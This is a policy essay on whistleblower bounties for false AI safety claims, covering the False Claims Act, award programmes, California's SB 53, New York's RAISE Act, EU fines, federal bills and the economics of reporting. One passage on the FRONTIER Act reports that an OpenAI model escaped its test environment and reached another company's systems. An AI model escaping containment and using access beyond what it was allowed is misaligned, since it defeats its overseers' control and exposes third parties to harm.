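# Whistleblower Bounties as a Way to Enforce Honest AI Safety Claims

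## How whistleblower bounties work and what an AI safety representation is

A whistleblower bounty is a payment the law promises to someone who exposes wrongdoing, usually a share of the money the government recovers. The main American example is the False Claims Act (FCA), which dates from the Civil War era and originally targeted defence contractors who cheated the government. It allows a private person, called a relator, to sue on the government's behalf in what is known as a qui tam suit. Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of that came from suits relators started, and most of the total concerned health care.

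AI developers publish the results of their own safety tests and describe the safeguards on their products. Outsiders can rarely check these statements, but employees often can, so a bounty for reporting false ones might help keep developers honest.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer sells a federal agency the use of a language model for $24 million, payable in 24 monthly invoices. In its bid, the developer reports that the model's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, such as requests for help in building a weapon. Two months earlier, its engineers had run the same test on the same version of the model, and the safeguards had blocked 91%. That result means nine in a hundred dangerous requests get through, rather than the one in a hundred implied by the bid.

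The 99% figure is a safety representation, meaning a statement a developer makes to a government, investors, customers or the public about a model's test results, risks or safeguards. Many such statements appear in a safety framework, a published document that explains how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. The invented case is clearer than most real ones would be, because the conflicting figures concern the same test and model, and an engineer has the record. Safeguard tests differ in the requests they use and in what counts as a block, so two honest teams could get 99% and 91% for the same model.

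A developer is liable for a false figure only if it also had the required state of mind, which lawyers call scienter. Under the U.S. Code's *False claims* section, actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth all suffice, without proof of a specific intent to defraud. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape liability because the executive who signed the bid deliberately avoided reading the test report. The figure must also be material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision to pay.

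### The course of a suit

The engineer starts by filing a complaint in federal court in the government's name. Section 3730 of title 31 of the U.S. Code requires her to file it under seal and to give the government a copy, along with substantially all the material evidence she has. The developer does not receive the complaint at this stage. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and the court can extend it for good cause. Once she has filed, no other private person may bring a related suit on the same facts, so whistleblowers have a reason to file first.

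Secrecy gives investigators time to work before the developer learns of the suit, but it also means a safety claim like the 99% figure may stay in circulation until the seal is lifted.

Under the public disclosure bar, a court must dismiss a qui tam suit that repeats allegations already public through the news media or certain federal proceedings and reports, unless the government objects to the dismissal or the relator is an "original source". A relator can qualify as one by having told the government before the facts became public, or by having independent knowledge that materially adds to them. The bar is meant to stop parasitic suits, in which someone tries to collect by repeating what the public or the government already knows. The engineer who ran the test behind the 91% result would probably qualify because of that inside knowledge, while a stranger who read about the result in a newspaper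 probably would not.

The Justice Department then investigates and decides whether to take over the case, which is called intervening. The time this takes varies. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a May 2026 memorandum under which government lawyers are to review certain sealed suits within 60 days where practicable, and within 120 at most. These deadlines apply to suits about fraud on benefits programmes that states administer with federal money, so a suit over an AI contract would not ordinarily qualify. The law firm says other investigations may slow down as lawyers move to the priority cases.

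If the department intervenes, it has primary responsibility for the case and the engineer remains a party with a smaller role. If it declines, she may pursue the case alone. Suits that the government had declined to join produced more than $2.2 billion of the qui tam recoveries in fiscal 2025, according to Vinson & Elkins' *DOJ’s Prioritization of False Claims Act Cases Results in Settlements and Judgments*. That was a record, though a few very large cases can greatly change an annual total.

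Even when the relator proceeds alone, the department can dismiss the suit over her objection, provided that it notifies her and the court offers her a hearing. It can do so even after declining the case and letting her litigate it. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that recent revisions to the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers, encourage them to do this. Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the revisions before leaving for private practice, expects the department to use the power more aggressively.

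A recent appeal shows how this could matter for claims about test results. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She alleged that Pfizer had submitted fabricated or manipulated trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the agency would not otherwise have authorised the vaccine, and that the government's purchases therefore rested on fraud. The government initially declined to intervene, but after she had amended her complaint twice, it moved to intervene and dismiss the case. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with litigation. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Judge Willett (2026) explained in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the government keeps control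 of the claim even when a relator brings the suit.

No jury heard Jackson's evidence, so the case doesn't show whether she was right. But the government could be in the same position with AI, as both the customer and the holder of the claim. An administration that wanted to keep using a developer's model could ask a court to dismiss a suit over the model's safeguards, and under the Fifth Circuit's reading the court would have little reason to refuse.

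The government can settle a surviving suit over the relator's objection if the court, after a hearing, finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable. The relator can drop the case only with written consent from both the court and the Attorney General. This makes it harder for a developer to buy her silence once she has filed.

Qui tam suits also may not survive in their present form. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit held that relators are not federal officers whom the President must appoint, because they hold no continuing position. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that the court sent two other constitutional objections back to the trial judge, and that three Supreme Court justices have signalled interest in the issue. The provisions remain in force for now, and every federal appeals court to consider such a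 challenge has rejected it.

### What the developer pays and what the relator receives

The basic liability formula is short:

Liability = 3 × (the government's damages) + (number of false claims × penalty per claim)

Each false claim now carries a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619, according to *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Agencies normally raise such penalties every year with inflation. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, budget director Russell Vought (2026) told them to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data needed for the adjustment.

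Suppose that, in the invented case, the weaker safeguards made the service worth $4 million less than the agency paid, and a court counts each of the 24 invoices as a false claim. Triple damages would come to $12 million, and penalties would add about $343,000 to $687,000. The developer would owe roughly $12.3 million to $12.7 million, plus the costs of the lawsuit.

If the government intervenes, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds, depending on how much she contributed to the case. If it does not, she receives 25 to 30 percent. If the government collected the full sum, the engineer would get about $1.9 million to $3.2 million with intervention and $3.1 million to $3.8 million without it. The developer would also pay her reasonable legal fees and expenses.

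Almost all of this comes from the damages. If the agency could show no financial loss, because nobody had misused the model and the service had otherwise worked, it would recover only the penalties on 24 invoices. The engineer's share would then be between about $52,000 and $206,000. A bounty that pays a percentage of money lost is generous when fraud inflates a bill, but it may be small when the danger is a rare catastrophe that has not happened.

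Several rules adjust the sums:

- A relator who planned and initiated the fraud may see her share cut, and one whom a court convicts for her role in it gets nothing.
- If the case rests primarily on public disclosures and the government takes it over, the court may award no more than 10 percent.
- A relator who goes on alone and loses may have to pay the developer's legal fees, but only if her claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or mainly meant to harass.
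- A developer that reports its own violation within 30 days of learning of it, and cooperates fully, can ask the court to reduce triple damages to double.

A developer can get that last discount only if no action over the violation has begun and it does not know of an investigation. On a plain reading, the engineer's sealed complaint would rule the discout out. A developer that discovers a false figure therefore has a reason to confess quickly, before an employee files, and the threat of a bounty could prompt some corrections without a payment to anyone.

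### Award programmes

An award programme also pays for information, but the agency alone decides whether to bring a case. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, a person who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the information leads to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, though two individuals sent some 12,000 of them. These figures do not give a success rate, because awards are made only after a case has ended.

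If the engineer took her evidence to such a programme and the agency did nothing, she would have no suit to continue. Leaving the suit to the agency also keeps a weak tip from putting a developer through litigation, and it avoids the constitutional dispute over private people suing for the government. However, the agency must have the staff and the will to act, and it must collect money before it can pay a whistleblower. The SEC's report mentions a whistleblower who substantially advanced an investigation but received no payment with the final order, because the agency had collected nothing by then.

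Some programmes pay a fixed amount rather than a percentage. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced one that pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information leading to criminal charges over certain kinds of fraud on federal programmes. Whistleblowers are paid when prosecutors file the charges. Morrison Foerster's *FCA Enforcement Monthly* (2026) predicts that the programme will increase qui tam filings, because whistleblowers may seek both this payment and a share under the FCA, which could be much larger. For an engineer on an AI developer's salary, a fixed payment of that size would hardly make up for losing a job.

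### Protection from retaliation

The law treats that loss separately. Under the FCA, an employee, contractor or agent who is dismissed, demoted, threatened or harassed by an employer for trying to stop a violation can sue within three years for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. This remedy aims to restore the whistleblower's position and includes no share of what the government recovers. It is available even to someone who never brings a qui tam suit.

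She still has to show that she engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew of it, and that it caused the retaliation. Jackson also brought such a claim, after Ventavia dismissed her on the day she contacted the FDA. The trial court found that she had not adequately alleged either protected activity or the company's knowledge of it, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that the claim failed. The protection covers only efforts to stop violations of the FCA itself. An engineer who objects to a false number in a blog post would have a hard time invoking it if no federal payment were involved.

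### Four audiences, and the limits of the False Claims Act

The same 99% figure can reach four audiences, and different law applies to each:

- A government buyer may see it in a bid, a contract certification or a progress report. This is the FCA's territory.
- A regulator may receive it in a required filing, where the consequences of a false figure depend on the AI statute in question.
- Investors may rely on it when they value the company. Securities law applies, and the SEC can pay for tips.
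- The public, including ordinary customers, may read it on the developer's website. Consumer-protection law covers some deceptive claims of this kind.

The FCA covers little beyond the first of these because Congress defined a "claim" as a request or demand for money or property. The request must be made either to the United States or to a contractor, grantee or similar recipient that will spend federal money on the government's behalf or to advance a government programme. A related provision covers lies told to avoid paying money owed to the government. A developer that posts a false test result on its website has not asked the government for money or property, so a relator may have no case even if the statement misleads millions of people. Most published safety claims are in this position.

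Some of these statements can still lead to false claims for government money. A developer might copy the website figure into a bid, or sell its model to a federal contractor that bills the government for work that depends on the model. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that a vendor that knows its product is subject to government requirements can be liable for "causing" the contractor's false claim, even if the vendor has no federal contract. Jackson's theory suggests a longer route, in which false data wins a regulator's approval and the approval leads to a government purchase, but the case was dismissed before the theory could be tested at trial.

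The Act covers a growing market. Fina and Suzor report in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023. They expect most FCA cases against AI contractors to concern overstated model capabilities. O'Melveny also expects more enforcement. Both forecasts come from lawyers who work in this field and stand to gain from more enforcement, and O'Melveny's examples of government action over exaggerated AI claims were all brought under other laws.

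A bounty for false safety representations in general would therefore need either a new statute or an existing programme aimed at another audience. Either way, it would work by making developers see more risk in writing 99% when the test found 91%. Today an engineer who speaks up about a public claim may risk her career with no prospect of a reward. The promise of a few million dollars might persuade her to come forward, and that prospect might deter the developer from making a false claim, but the money would also attract people with weak evidence or allegations taken from others. The open question is whether a bounty raises the chance of exposure enough to change what developers say without bringing too many bad suits.

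## What AI laws and bills say about false safety statements, and whether a bounty could be added

California and New York have both passed laws against false statements about the most severe risks from AI. These laws cover statements to the public, which the FCA mostly does not. Neither law pays people who expose a false statement or lets them sue over it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing would fall outside the Act. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the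 year before.

The Act bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they follow the safety frameworks it requires them to publish. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

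The exemption requires both honesty and reasonable care, so SB 53 is stricter than the FCA in one respect. An honest but careless mistake could violate SB 53, but it does not violate the FCA, because carelessness falls short of reckless disregard. Suppose the executive who published the 99% figure sincerely believed it but never asked whether her engineers had run the test again. A court could find that she acted in good faith but that her statement was unreasonable.

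The definition of catastrophic risk considerably narrows what the Act covers. It includes only the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

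*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that tests these limits. A company's internal evaluation finds that users could get its new model to carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the results. Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53 passed, thought it highly uncertain that the company had broken any law. It would still be uncertain in California today. The damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the company may not have made a false statement about *catastrophic* risk unless the attacks could also injure more than 50 people. A large developer might still be liable if its statement hid a failure to follow its safety framework.

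Only large developers face a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The Act also bars smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk but sets no fine for them. It leaves open whether a false figure that stays online for a year is one violation or many. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Legislators softened the bill near the end, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

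Those protections now cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. SB 53 protects reports that a developer has violated the Act, including by making a false statement that breaks the rules above. An engineer who reported such a statement would need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer had violated the Act. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, but that limit does not apply to reports of violations.

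If the developer punished her anyway, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to its decision. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and can award attorney's fees if she wins. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees in other jobs. The Act provides no payment for the information itself.

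### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026. The final text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeats California's rules on false statements almost word for word, including the good-faith exemption, and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

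The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, only the Attorney General can enforce the rules on false statements, and the Act states that it creates no private right of action.

New York gives AI whistleblowers less protection than California does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. An engineer there would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is a fairly good fallback. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, recommend that law as a model because it covers dangers to public health and safety.

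Adding qui tam suits to either Act would mean rewriting its enforcement section, since both leave the decision to sue with the Attorney General. An award programme would fit more easily, because the Attorney General would still bring every case and the state would pay the whistleblower out of the penalty.

More enforcement could also make developers say less. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, a participant objected that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk if a court might find any statement misleading. The two Acts limit this effect by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and to summarise their risk assessments whenever they deploy a new frontier model. But interviews, blog posts and extra test results are voluntary, and some developers might stop providing them because a bounty would make lawsuits over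 them more likely.

### European fines for misleading regulators

The EU's AI Act penalises false answers to regulators more directly than false statements to the public. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Article 99 sets a lower maximum, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify products.

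A false 99% figure on a website would not trigger these particular provisions, but repeating it in reply to a Commission request could. The EU's AI Office has a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and EU law protects people who report violations but does not offer them a share of the fine.

### The federal bills

The main proposals in Congress would protect AI whistleblowers but not pay them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and two representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the employer has broken no law. The report would have to go to the government or to someone inside the company, so a leak to a newspaper would not qualify. Employers could not use a contract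 to make employees give up these rights.

Under that standard, the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would no longer need to show that misrepresenting the tests was illegal, but she would need to show that the danger was specific. An employee who knew that a figure was false but could not point to a specific danger might have a weaker claim.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered it the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

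The sponsors of the Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, released a discussion draft in June 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes duties for large developers much like California's. Developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose risk assessments when they release a model. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The summary mentions no separate ban on false statements, so the government might have to treat a false test result as a failure to publish a proper report.

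A worker who suffered retaliation would have much the same remedies under the draft as under the FCA, but would not receive a relator's share. The draft protects only people who report violations of federal AI law, so it is narrower than Grassley's bill.

Part of the draft has since become a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House in July and provides for audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI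 bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

One bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, does include a bounty. Senators introduced it in 2025, and it would have the Commerce Department pay people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips. It concerns export controls, so an engineer with evidence of a false safety claim could not use it.

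Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft from October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such suits could punish a false safety claim after someone is hurt, but they would give insiders no new reason to report it earlier.

### What a reward would be worth

The table shows what a whistleblower could receive under each of these laws if legislators added a reward of 15 to 30 percent, the usual range under the FCA, and the government collected the maximum penalty.

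| Law and example | Maximum penalty | Reward of 15 to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $150,000 to $300,000 |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $450,000 to $900,000 |
| Great American AI Act draft, violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | $4.5 million to $9 million |
| EU AI Act, developer with €5 billion in turnover | €150 million | €22.5 million to €45 million |

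Real penalties would usually be lower. Even the maximum in California looks small compared with what an employee might lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of engineers at the AI developer Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. A $300,000 reward would replace a little over six months of that pay.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If it had not, California's maximum penalty for one violation would have covered only about half his loss, even if he had received all of it. If legislators had kept the original $10 million maximum, a 30 percent bounty could have reached $3 million.

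So an SB 53 bounty would probably need higher penalties to persuade many well-paid engineers to report. The federal draft's daily fines would produce a larger sum, but a whistleblower might delay her report while the fines added up. Rewarding only the first person to report would reduce that temptation.

### Why many advocates want protection without payment

Several of the people working hardest on AI whistleblower law have not asked for a bounty. Ganz and Koch recommend many measures, including double back pay, explicit protection for equity, temporary legal status for foreign workers who would otherwise lose their visas, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. The closest they come to a reward is proposing that fines for retaliation go to the person harmed. This would compensate people for retaliation, not for information, so an engineer who exposed a false claim would receive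 nothing if her employer did not retaliate.

They say potential whistleblowers stay quiet mainly because they believe nobody will act. They propose setting deadlines for investigators and giving agencies enough technical expertise to understand a report. If they are right, an award programme at an understaffed agency would change little, because an engineer would expect neither action nor money. A qui tam suit handles this problem better, since the relator can usually continue the case if the government declines to take it over.

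Bullock and Arnold argue mainly that anti-retaliation laws place little burden on companies. A company can comply by not retaliating, and the law does not delay products or prescribe safety practices. They note that even commentators who tend to oppose AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado, reacted favourably to California's proposed protections. It would be harder to win support for a bounty, because companies would have to defend more lawsuits, some of them weak. But they support their case for whistleblowers with the record of the SEC's programme, which had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people. That programme pays for tips, so its record is poor evidence that protection alone would bring in as much information.

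Companies also worry about trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that an overly broad law could let employees take valuable secrets to a competitor. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret confidentially to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A developer might argue that someone hoping for a reward had another purpose. Ganz and Koch want whistleblower laws to apply regardless of motive, and a bounty law would need a similar rule.

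The best argument for paying whistleblowers is that legal protection from retaliation is limited. A retaliation suit can at most put an engineer back where she would have been, often after years of litigation, and she may lose. If there is any real chance of retaliation, she can therefore expect to end up worse off than if she had kept quiet. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in cases like that of a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. A whistleblower would not have to prove retaliation to receive a reward for accurate information.

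A bounty could also reach people whom the current bills leave out. Developers rely on outside researchers, some of them unpaid, to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Sayidali and colleagues note that the bills protect only workers whom a company pays, while the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. But a bounty would not stop a developer from suing over a confidentiality agreement. The SEC also has a rule under which imposing an agreement that silences whistleblowers is itself a violation, and an AI bounty would probably need a similar rule.

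The Great American AI Act would rely more on public enforcement. Large developers would have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and give them sufficient access to company materials. An auditor might find the 91% test without an engineer risking her career. One weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, although the Center could revoke the licence of any auditor that failed to stay independent.

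Under the draft Great American AI Act, state attorneys general would share the power to enforce the law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) explains that this keeps enforcement from depending on the federal government alone. Shared enforcement would help in a situation like Jackson's, because a state could still act against a developer even if federal agencies wanted to keep using its model.

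### Could Congress let insiders sue?

Unlike an award programme, a federal qui tam law for AI safety claims would have to overcome objections under Articles II and III of the Constitution. Article II gives executive power to the President, and Article III limits who may sue in federal court.

Article III normally requires a plaintiff to have an injury of her own in order to have standing to sue. A relator has not lost the money that the government lost. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the prospect of a bounty is not enough, since a person who bets on the outcome of a lawsuit also stands to gain from it. But the Court reasoned that the FCA assigns the relator part of the government's claim for damages, so she can rely on the government's injury. The long history of qui tam suits in England and the early United States supported this conclusion.

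The reasoning works well when a federal agency has overpaid for a model. It is less certain when a false claim misleads only the public, because the government then has no damages to assign and its injury would be the violation of its law. The Court in *Stevens* recognised that kind of injury, and in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010) a federal appeals court allowed a private person to sue over false patent markings on that basis. Congress would improve the new law's chances in court by stating in it that the relator is assigned part of the government's claim to a penalty.

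*Stevens* expressly left the Article II question open. The Eleventh Circuit is the most recent appeals court to take up part of it, in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, alleged in 2019 that her employer and related companies had used false diagnosis codes to collect too much from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The government declined to join her suit. In 2024, the defendants argued that the qui tam provisions were unconstitutional. The trial judge agreed, holding that relators are federal officers whom the President must appoint, and dismissed the case.

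The Eleventh Circuit disagreed. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position established by law. The court found that relators hold no such position, so it did not need to decide how much authority they exercise.

It compared relators with a surgeon who examined pension applicants as they came in and a merchant whom officials selected to value particular imported goods. The Supreme Court had refused to treat either as an officer in the nineteenth century. A relator likewise works on a single case and has no duties once it ends. She receives a one-time share of the recovery, and only if she wins. If she abandons the case, no other relator can take her place, and if she dies, her estate continues the claim.

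The defendants' best precedent was *Morrison v. Olson*, where the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel as an officer even though she had only one temporary task. The Eleventh Circuit answered that an independent counsel was on the public payroll and that a successor could take over the investigation. Alexia Morrison, the counsel in that case, had replaced an earlier one.

None of this depends on what the fraud is about, so an AI law that copied the FCA's structure should pass the same test. A different structure might fail. For example, if Congress let the licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act sue developers for a share of the penalties, the auditors would hold a lasting role under federal law and could bring repeated cases. That looks more like an office than Zafirov's position did.

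### The questions the Eleventh Circuit sent back

The trial judge must now consider two other objections. The defendants argue that the President cannot see that the laws are faithfully executed, as the Take Care Clause requires, without enough control over relators. They also argue that suing to enforce federal law on the government's behalf is part of the executive power that the Vesting Clause gives to the President.

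The answer to the Take Care objection is that the government already has a great deal of control over a relator's suit. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Polansky*, a court must grant the government's request to dismiss in "all but the most exceptional cases". Making it easier for the Justice Department to end a suit makes the law less vulnerable to challenge under Article II, but it also leaves a relator less able to act against an AI developer that the administration favours.

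Government control over the suit is a weaker answer to the Vesting Clause objection, because if only the executive branch may start such a suit, the power to stop it later might not be enough. Zafirov and the government replied that relators are private parties who pursue a private interest and do not exercise executive power. Early Congresses passed qui tam laws, which also supports their side, although the trial judge did not find that history persuasive. The appeals court did not rule on either argument.

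The Justice Department has so far defended the law, and it joined Zafirov's case only to do so. The Eleventh Circuit listed decisions from the Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits that rejected the Appointments Clause objection. The Ninth Circuit's decision matters most here because that circuit covers California, where most frontier developers are based. A relator who sued there would have precedent on her side unless the Supreme Court changed the law.

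The Court may get that opportunity through a case in the Third Circuit. Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, is appealing a judgment of about $1.6 billion over its marketing of HIV drugs and has raised the Article II objections. A ruling for Janssen would create a conflict among the appeals courts and make Supreme Court review much more likely. Congress could prepare for this by creating an award programme alongside any new qui tam right, so that whistleblowers could still be rewarded if courts struck down the right to sue.

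### State bounties and federal preemption

A state bounty law could avoid the Article II objection, because Article II concerns the President's power to enforce federal law, and a relator suing under a California statute would enforce that state's law on its behalf. She could also sue in state court, where the Article III rules on standing do not apply. California already allows qui tam suits over fraud on the state, and it lets workers sue for some labour-law penalties that would otherwise go to the state alone.

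A state bounty risks preemption, in which valid federal law displaces a conflicting state law. For three years after passage, the draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace the frontier-developer laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared all three with the draft.

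The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan prefers to say that the draft would "federalize" these laws, since it would turn similar duties into a national standard that states could help enforce. The choice of word makes little difference to a state bounty, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a reward attached to its penalties would lapse with them. The sponsors' materials describe no federal reward to replace it.

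A state would have a better chance if it put the bounty in a law that applied to every industry. The draft would leave general laws in place, including consumer-privacy rules and product-liability claims, as well as laws on how companies deploy or use AI. California could, for example, offer a reward for exposing false safety claims about any product sold in the state. A developer would find it hard to argue that such a law targeted AI development. But carmakers and toy companies would then face bounty suits too, and they would probably oppose the law.

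Congress has not passed the draft, and for now the federal government would have to challenge state AI laws in court. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that New York's law could face a challenge from the Justice Department, following a White House executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the statute.

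## Economic models and laboratory experiments on paying for reports

A bounty under any of these laws would work by making false claims less profitable. Economists usually analyse this with the theory of crime that Gary Becker proposed in the 1960s, which treats lawbreaking as a rational economic activity. In this theory, a company breaks the law when it expects to gain more than it expects to pay.

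### When overstating pays

For an AI developer, the condition is:

Overstating pays if: gain > chance of paying the sanction × size of the sanction

In the invented case, the developer would owe about $12.5 million if a court found against it. If the false 99% figure won the $24 million contract, and the contract brought in $6 million of profit, lying is profitable unless the chance of having to pay is at least 48%. Lost customers would add to the sanction and lower that threshold.

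The chance of paying depends partly on how many people know the truth. If n people know, and each independently has a probability q of reporting, then:

Chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose 20 employees know that the safeguards blocked only 91%. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If a bounty raised each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would more than triple, to about 64%, even though on average 19 out of 20 would still stay silent.

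Exposure does not always lead to a sanction, because the government may ignore a report or lose in court. If only half of exposures led to the full sanction, a 64% chance of exposure would mean an expected sanction of about $4 million, which is still less than the developer's gain. Each of the 20 insiders would need about a 15% chance of reporting for the expected sanction to match the gain.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They have the same managers, hold equity in the same company and hear the same explanation of why two test results differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole team accepts the explanation and nobody reports, and that otherwise each person has a 10% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance of exposure drops from 64% to 44%. People may also hold back in the hope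 that someone else will take the risk, although the rule that only the first relator can sue gives them a reason not to wait. In a close-knit team, the formula probably still overstates the chance of exposure.

### What the engineer stands to gain and lose

The engineer must similarly weigh her expected reward, which is the relator share times the sanction times the chance of success, against the pay, equity and future earnings she would lose if the company forced her out. The figures below are all assumptions, although the first year's pay is close to the median that Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic.

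| Item | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Sanction | $12.5 million |
| Relator share | 20% |
| Chance of success | 50% |
| **Expected reward** | **$1.25 million** |
| Pay lost during a year out of work | $550,000 |
| Equity forfeited | $1 million |
| Lower earnings later in her career | $750,000 |
| Chance of losing her job | 60% |
| **Expected loss** | **$1.38 million** |

On these figures she would lose about $130,000 on average by reporting, and she might wait years for the reward. Slightly different assumptions would reverse the result. If the bounty were 30 percent of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, her expected loss would be much larger, because her expected reward would be only $150,000.

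Protection from retaliation can matter as much as the reward. If a better law cut her chance of losing her job from 60% to 30%, her expected loss would fall to $690,000, and the expected reward would exceed it. Without the reward, she would still expect to lose that much.

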